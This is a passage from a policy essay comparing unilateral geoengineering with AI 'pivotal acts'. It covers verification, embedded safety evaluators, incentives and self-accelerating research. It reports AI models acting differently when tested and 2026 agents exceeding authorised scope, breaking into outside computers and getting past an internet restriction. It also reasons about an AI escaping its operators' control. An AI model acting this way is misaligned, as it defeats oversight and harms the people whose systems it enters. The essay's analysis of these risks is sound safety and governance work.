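Yahav and colleagues avoid the problem by judging conduct instead of harm. If one state accuses another of causing a drought, the first step is to check whether the accused exceeded its agreed limit. If it didn't, the complaint fails, even if the drought was real. This rule would make it hard to invent a grievance, but farmers harmed by a permitted programme would get nothing. The rule also doesn't apply to a lone deployer, which has agreed to no limit.

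Some harms from AI are easier to trace than others. After a computer break-in, investigators can follow the logs, though the AI's developer holds many of them. If clerks in another country lose their jobs after a firm starts selling office-work AI, economists have to estimate what employment would have been without it, just as scientists would have to estimate whether a drought would have happened without geoengineering.

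### Whether the reasons are true

Other governments could check most of what a heat-stricken government said to defend its geoengineering. Temperature and death records would show how bad the heat was, and foreign scientists could run their own models of the benefits. If the government promised to stop at half a degree of cooling, satellites would show whether the aerosol layer kept growing. Other governments couldn't verify its motives, but they could check whether it kept a promise about the size of the programme without knowing them.

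A developer planning a pivotal act would ask outsiders to accept three claims they can't check in this way. One is that the danger is imminent, which depends on what somebody else is about to build. The best evidence would be inside a rival's laboratory, and a developer that got it by spying might not be able to publish it.

Outsiders would also have to believe that the developer's own AI is safe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of methods for verifying AI agreements reports that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Baker and colleagues caution that a model can pass an agreed test that doesn't capture what people were worried about.

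The last claim is that the act will stop where the developer says it will. No instrument can measure this beforehand. Afterwards, outsiders might see that the developer had broken its word, but they could no longer respond.

The developer could let outsiders examine its evidence before it acted, but that would reveal the plan to its rivals.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outsiders check some of its claims from inside the company. Sam Altman matched the commitment for OpenAI the same month and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

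Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work at first, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. The Accenture arrangement does not seem to meet that standard.

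METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is a stronger candidate because it says it takes no money from AI companies, but David Sacks has questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Another evaluator, the biosecurity group SecureBio, has less access and needs approval to publish.

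OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months, the longest of the published terms, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors.

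Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access. She said that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what Altman pledged.

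These programmes give outsiders better evidence than they had before about whether a system is safe. They provide little evidence about a company's intentions, because OpenAI's four assessors are there to study its models and tests, not its leaders' plans for them. METR's team at Anthropic can report on the company's practices, so it has a better chance of noticing if staff were preparing something aggressive. Each company chose its own evaluators, which limits what their reports can prove to a foreign government.

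### What would persuade a sceptical government

Even with better instruments, governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the negotiations before the 1963 nuclear test ban, in which each side had its own number of inspections it would accept. Neither number came from technical experts. They couldn't agree, so the treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

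A rehearsal would probably persuade a sceptic more than any estimate of accuracy. Yahav and colleagues suggest that one member of a cooling coalition should deliberately exceed its limit by an amount announced in advance, to test whether the others can detect and trace the excess. The exercise would be more convincing if the monitors didn't know who would cheat or by how much, and if they included the sceptical government's own scientists. The coalition should also publish its rainfall forecasts before the first measurable cooling, so that critics could compare them with what happened.

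The United States and China could run a similar exercise for AI. Each would hide a few clusters of chips on its own territory and challenge the other to find them. If inspectors kept finding sites of 2,000 or 3,000 chips, governments would have reason to trust limits that now look unenforceable. If inspectors missed sites of 20,000, a treaty based on counting chips would need much better intelligence or a much earlier start.

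Claims about a model's safety need a different check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them and publish their findings. A foreign government would take the findings more seriously if it could choose some of the evaluators. It would learn most if they refuted an important claim and the company held back a profitable model as a result.

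For a pivotal act, a sceptical government would reasonably ask for more. It would want its own experts to reproduce the alleged danger, test the AI meant to prevent it, and hold a switch that could stop the operation, and a developer that agreed to this would no longer be acting alone.

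## Where artificial intelligence differs

AI has many uses, makes money for companies, can help to build its own successor, and sometimes does things its developer never asked for. Comparing a pivotal act with a cooling programme instead treats a powerful AI like a fleet of aircraft, an expensive machine that does one job when its owner tells it to. Each of these differences weakens some of the lessons from geoengineering but not others. Apart from AI Impacts, hardly anyone has compared the two technologies on these points, so most of the comparisons are inferences.

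### Many uses instead of one

States would give up little by banning stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) today, and a state preparing a large programme would be easy to spot. Both are true because SAI does little except cool the planet.

If every government signed the non-use agreement tomorrow, a few start-ups would close and some researchers would change subject. Future governments would lose an option they might badly want during lethal heat, which could be a heavy loss, but nobody would feel it this year. The aircraft also have no obvious other market. Manufacturers could build a plane that carries heavy loads to 20 km but haven't, which suggests that nobody else wants one. A state that ordered a hundred would find it hard to give an innocent reason.

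An AI capable of a pivotal act would probably also be a product, a weapon and a research tool. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology partly for this reason, since a model that helps design drugs could also help design pathogens. It also compares AI with the steam engine and electricity, which changed work in nearly every industry. A ban on the most capable systems would therefore deprive almost everybody of some benefits. Under MIRI's draft treaty, people could presumably keep the products they already use but would give up better ones, perhaps including new medicines, possibly for decades.

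Preparations for a pivotal act would also look like ordinary business. A developer planning to disable the world's data centres would need a model very good at breaking into computers, but security firms will pay for the same skill to find vulnerabilities before criminals do. It would need a great many chips, as all its rivals do, and would probably keep its strongest model inside the company for months, as a cautious developer does.

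Suppose, for illustration, that one large AI project in a hundred is preparing a pivotal act, and analysts look for a sign that appears in 90% of real cases. If 30% of ordinary projects show the same sign, about 31 projects in every hundred will look suspicious, and each of them has only a 3% chance of being the real one. A rival that attacked every suspicious project would hit, on average, 33 harmless ones for each dangerous one. If only 1% of ordinary projects showed the sign, as might be true of heavy high-altitude aircraft for geoengineering, the chance would be 48%.

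Some researchers would reply that geoengineering has security uses too. Young (2023), in *Considering stratospheric aerosol injections beyond an environmental frame*, points out that the idea developed during the Cold War, when the superpowers hoped to control the weather for military advantage. She argues that the usual discussion focuses too much on countries that suffer badly from warming. Powerful states that suffer little might want to develop the technology first and control it, as they did with nuclear weapons. She also argues that security officials struggle with climate change because it has no clear enemy or single remedy. SAI would give them a visible measure that works quickly, so they might use it even if the climate had not crossed any scientific threshold.

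Young gives good reasons why a state might want to control the cooling, but she doesn't show that SAI can do much else. It would make a poor weapon because nobody can aim it well. According to the introduction to Lazard's Carnegie study, climate models give conflicting results on whether rainfall in some regions would rise or fall, and part of this uncertainty comes from natural variation that no model can remove. Public budgets also show little sign of a race. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* finds $1.8 million of publicly reported funding from China and no evidence of government spending in India, though information from China is scarce. The two technologies therefore do differ, even if a security-minded government would lose more than anyone else from a ban on SAI.

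Part of Young's argument applies more strongly to AI. She expects that having the technology will itself make it easier to declare an emergency. A developer that had spent years building the means for a pivotal act might likewise find it easy to conclude that it was time to carry one out. Outsiders would also find it harder to check the developer's claim of an emergency than a government's claim about a heatwave.

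Prohibiting AI would mean giving up far more benefits than prohibiting solar geoengineering, but the case for prohibiting unilateral acts still holds. Martin and Moore would forbid unilateral cooling of the planet but not cooling itself. Governments could similarly forbid anyone to use AI to disable other countries' computers while allowing its other uses, so nobody would lose a product. Makrehchi recommends ordinary standards and audits for most uses of AI and stricter tools, such as capability thresholds and staged deployment, for the extreme ones. A ban on the act would be hard to police because the preparations look ordinary. It would depend largely on the fear of penalties and on employees who refused to take part or reported the plan.

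### Customers and investors

No state has used solar geoengineering to cool the planet, which is an encouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that companies and governments will hold back from dangerous AI. But commercial incentives to develop AI weaken this lesson more than any other from the analogy.

According to POST, the world spent about $340 million on solar geoengineering research between 2007 and 2025, about half of it from public sources. SRM360's *SRM Funding* (2026) gives a total of $267 million through 2025 and describes its method as conservative. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the capital spending that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned for 2026 alone at about $725 billion, which works out to about $340 million every four hours.

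Much of the companies' capital spending pays for data centres that serve ordinary customers rather than for research. But if only 1% of it went towards developing new models, that would still be 21 times what the world spent on solar geoengineering research over 19 years. Five days of the companies' planned spending would cover the $10 billion cost of cooling the planet for a year, so a lack of money does not explain why nobody has done it.

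According to Heninger's AI Impacts case study, opponents stopped the research in two ways. Climate scientists, most of whom oppose geoengineering, write the UN climate assessments that government funders seem to follow, so governments rarely pay for the research. When somebody proposes an outdoor experiment anyway, environmental groups campaign against it. When Heninger wrote in 2023, scientists had tried twice since 2010 to test SAI outdoors, and neither test had gone ahead.

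Heninger doubts that the two most common arguments against SAI explain the restraint. Critics warn that cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions, but governments already cut emissions far less than a rational actor would, so he thinks nobody can say how cooling would change their behaviour. Critics also object that no global body governs SAI, but large countries often pursue their own interests when international law is unclear.

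His case study also suggests another explanation, that few actors had much to gain. A coastal city facing floods could build levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year and might like to protect their market, but they could face a backlash and lose access to important customers. Even a large country would have only a modest net gain. This supports Korzekwa's doubt about whether leaving such technologies alone counts as restraint, since these actors had little incentive to use them.

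These explanations predict different things once someone finds a way to profit from cooling. If scientists' disapproval holds people back, it should slow a company too. If people have held back because there was no profit in it, investors should fund a company as soon as it offers them one.

Stardust Solutions, a solar geoengineering startup, intends to sell governments a complete system for making, spreading and monitoring sun-reflecting particles. Hiar and Mathiesen (2025), in *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, report that its backers include Silicon Valley investors and the Agnelli family's holding company. A $60 million funding round brought its total to $75 million, which SRM360 puts at 28% of all known funding for the field. According to Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*, the company aims to build the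 system by 2030, and its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says Stardust will not deploy it until governments authorise this.

The company planned tests for 2026, starting in April, inside a modified aircraft at about 18 km. The crew would draw in stratospheric air and study how the particles behaved in it, instead of releasing them. It is unclear whether these flights took place. *Stardust*, an entry in SRM360's list of outdoor experiments, gives the status of the company's tests as undisclosed but says it appears to have done some. *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global*, a report in the Argentine newspaper La Capital, says the company has tested its particles only in the laboratory.

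In May, Stardust published several papers, not yet peer reviewed, on silica and calcium carbonate particles. Outside experts gave mixed reactions in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*. David Keith liked some of the chemistry but thought the dispersal method was still a few orders of magnitude short of practical use. Ali Akherati, who works on aerosols at the non-profit Reflective, noted that the company had measured chemical reactions at room temperature, far from stratospheric conditions. He also expected natural sulfuric acid to coat the particles, giving them the surface chemistry the company wants to avoid. Keith worried that a well-funded company would oversell its product.

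Stardust shows that the prospect of profit can attract money to a field that most scientists who study it have disapproved of. But its plan depends on selling to governments, which can end it by not buying. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia Business School, told Hiar and Mathiesen that investors would be unreasonable to expect a government to buy the company's patents for a billion dollars. Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits", had 13 months of cash left in December, according to Green Prophet. An AI company sells to so many businesses and individuals that no single buyer can close it down by refusing to buy.

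Opposition to geoengineering research is also weakening. SRM360 finds that funding in 2021–2025 was 11 times the level of ten years earlier, and that funders have already committed another $154 million for 2026 and later. The UK's research agency ARIA will support five small outdoor experiments. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the meeting as a hesitant coming out for the field. According to Heninger, scientists held the field back largely through their influence on public money. SRM360 estimates that governments supplied only a third of the funding through 2025, so that influence now affects a smaller share of it.

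AI passed this stage years ago, and companies have now invested so much that restraint is expensive. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of chips that last five years. Leaving them idle would cost it $20 billion a year, plus any lost sales. A pause in training would cost less, because the chips could serve customers in the meantime, but the company would still have paid for capacity it had meant to use for better models. A government that declines to cool the planet would not face such a loss, because it has no fleet to leave idle.

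Norms held back stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) while the field was small and nobody's income depended on it, so they are most likely to work on uses of AI that nobody sells yet. Pivotal acts are one such use. They have no customers, and a company that burned the world's GPUs would destroy its customers' equipment and its own market. Commercial incentives therefore push companies towards releasing powerful systems without asking anyone, but away from pivotal acts. The incentive against pivotal acts is weaker if a government takes over a developer, since a government doesn't depend on sales.

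### Research that speeds itself up

Releasing a tonne of sulfate this year does not make a tonne released next year more effective. The operators would learn from experience where and when to release it, but other countries could learn much of this by observing the particle layer by satellite. A state that began five years later could still get roughly the same cooling from the same number of aircraft. This is partly why opponents of a cooling programme have time to respond.

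An AI system can write code, run experiments and help to train its successor. If the successor is better at this work, each generation could take less time to arrive than the last. One of Makrehchi's five tests of whether AI has broken with the pattern of earlier technologies is whether systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight.

Evidence from 2026 shows rapid change that has not yet met that test. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace.

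These findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require half of the work to take no time, and a tenfold speedup would require 90%. The real effect could be smaller, since AI-led work still takes time and chips, or larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead.

Other evidence suggests that people remain the bottleneck. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Judging what is worth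 trying, and whether a result means anything, may be harder to automate than writing the code.

If this changes, a short lead could become decisive. Suppose two developers are seven weeks apart, roughly the median time that the leading model has recently stayed ahead, and each speeds up tenfold on reaching the same level of ability. The leader would make 70 weeks of ordinary progress in the seven weeks before its rival reached that level. With a speed-up of 1.35 times, it would make only nine and a half weeks of progress.

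Rivals respond in calendar time, and seven weeks is hardly enough to call a summit, let alone agree on inspections or build a competing system. At today's pace of AI progress that does little harm, since a developer seven weeks ahead can't overpower anybody. At ten times the pace, the same seven weeks might let the leader carry out a pivotal act while everyone else was still arguing about what had happened. Its rivals can foresee this, so they would have to act before the speed-up began, the same situation that led to a first strike in the earlier games. The leader could also use its advantage to slow its rivals down, which would widen the calendar gap too.

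The loop has limits. Experiments need chips and electricity, and Makrehchi lists limits on computing, energy and data among the signs that AI remains bounded. Rules could also slow the loop. It could run only four to six times a year under the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed to Congress. Governments would still have little time between generations, but more than they would without regulation.

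The difference is therefore one of kind, though the evidence doesn't yet show that it is large. In 2026, rivals still have time to respond to a developer's lead, but they can't count on having it later. Negotiations normally take years, so they would need to start while research still moves at roughly its present pace. With geoengineering, governments can reasonably wait to negotiate until a state starts ordering aircraft.

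### Systems that go beyond their instructions

People debating who should control solar geoengineering assume that it will do roughly what its controller decides. If a treaty body chose half a degree of cooling, aircraft would release the particles and the planet would cool by about that much. The climate might respond in ways the models had missed, but the particles could not deliberately evade the treaty, as an advanced AI system might.

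In 2026, AI agents at leading developers repeatedly went beyond what anyone had authorised, and some broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In at least one case, the developer worked out what its agents had done only after the victim reported the attack. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

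Not all of this shows that AI differs from other machines. Some of the break-ins happened because people had set up the tests badly, and faulty software could also make an aircraft release too many particles. But aerosols don't resist correction. Operators can reduce the next flights and wait for the excess to fall out of the air. An agent pursuing a goal may try to get around a safeguard, and in one of the 2026 incidents an agent got past a restriction on its internet access. This makes an agent harder to control than an aerosol, whether or not it wants anything in a human sense.

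Companies limit this danger in ordinary products by giving the AI few permissions, watching what it does and switching it off when it misbehaves. A pivotal act would require them to give up most of these protections. The system would need to enter other people's computers around the world, work faster than defenders could react, and keep going while people tried to stop it. An AI that can do this against hostile governments might also be able to do it against its operators.

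The risk also grows with the number of separate operations. Suppose the act takes 1,000 operations and the AI stays within its instructions in 99.9% of them, with independent failures. The chance that it never strays is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Most lapses might be harmless, but some would be in hospitals, power grids or military networks, and the actor would face retaliation for all of them. If the failures shared a cause, a perfect run would be more likely, but any failure would affect many places at once.

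A pivotal act is therefore more dangerous for the actor than cooling the planet. A government that cools too much faces angry neighbours and perhaps sanctions, and it can cut back its flights. A developer that loses control of its most powerful system may be the first victim, and it has nobody stronger to ask for help. This gives a selfish developer a reason to hold back that a selfish geoengineering state doesn't have. OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model suggests that developers sometimes hold back when they see a system fail. But a developer can act only on failures its tests reveal, and the developer most likely to attempt a pivotal act is one whose tests found nothing wrong.

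AI agents may act without orders, which also makes it harder for other states to respond. A cooling programme would need a fleet of aircraft flying under orders, so everyone would know it was deliberate. After a large cyberattack by an AI, a government would have to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack or lost control of a system. The rival would have good reason to claim an accident either way. Retaliating against an accident could start a war, and accepting a false excuse could let a pivotal act succeed. The incident channel between the United States and China might help settle such cases.

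Joint decisions lose some of their value for a similar reason. Parties that share control of a cooling programme more or less share control of its results, but sharing control of an AI that doesn't reliably follow instructions only spreads the responsibility. The advice to begin small and adjust still applies, except to a pivotal act, which can't start small. It matters more for AI than for SAI, because a developer can give a new system narrow permissions and a few customers before allowing more.

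### Which lessons carry over

The four differences affect ordinary AI releases and pivotal acts unequally, and sometimes have opposing effects. The conclusions below are judgments, and the one about rivals' time to respond would change first if research began to speed itself up.

| Lesson from geoengineering | Ordinary AI release | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| The people affected have a claim to a say | Holds | Holds, but the act depends on ignoring it |
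| Actors who each rely on their own judgment will act too often | Holds | Holds, and an unreliable AI makes a mistake more costly |
| The least cautious actor sets the level for everyone | Holds for the risk of catastrophe | Weakens, because the act tries to lower that risk by force |
| Having the tool makes an emergency easier to declare | Weakens, because a company needs no emergency to sell a product | Holds, and nobody can measure the danger independently |
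| People can leave a valuable technology alone | Fails for products already on sale | Weakens, but the act has no customers pushing for it |
| A ban costs little | Fails | Holds if the ban covers the act and not the technology |
| Others can see the preparations | Weakens, because they can see large data centres but not their purpose | Weakens further, because the preparations look like product development |
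| Rivals have time to respond | Holds at today's pace of research | Fails if a lead compounds |
| An actor can start small and adjust | Holds while the developer hosts the system | Fails |
| The tool does roughly what its owner decides | Weakens | Fails unless the developer has solved alignment |
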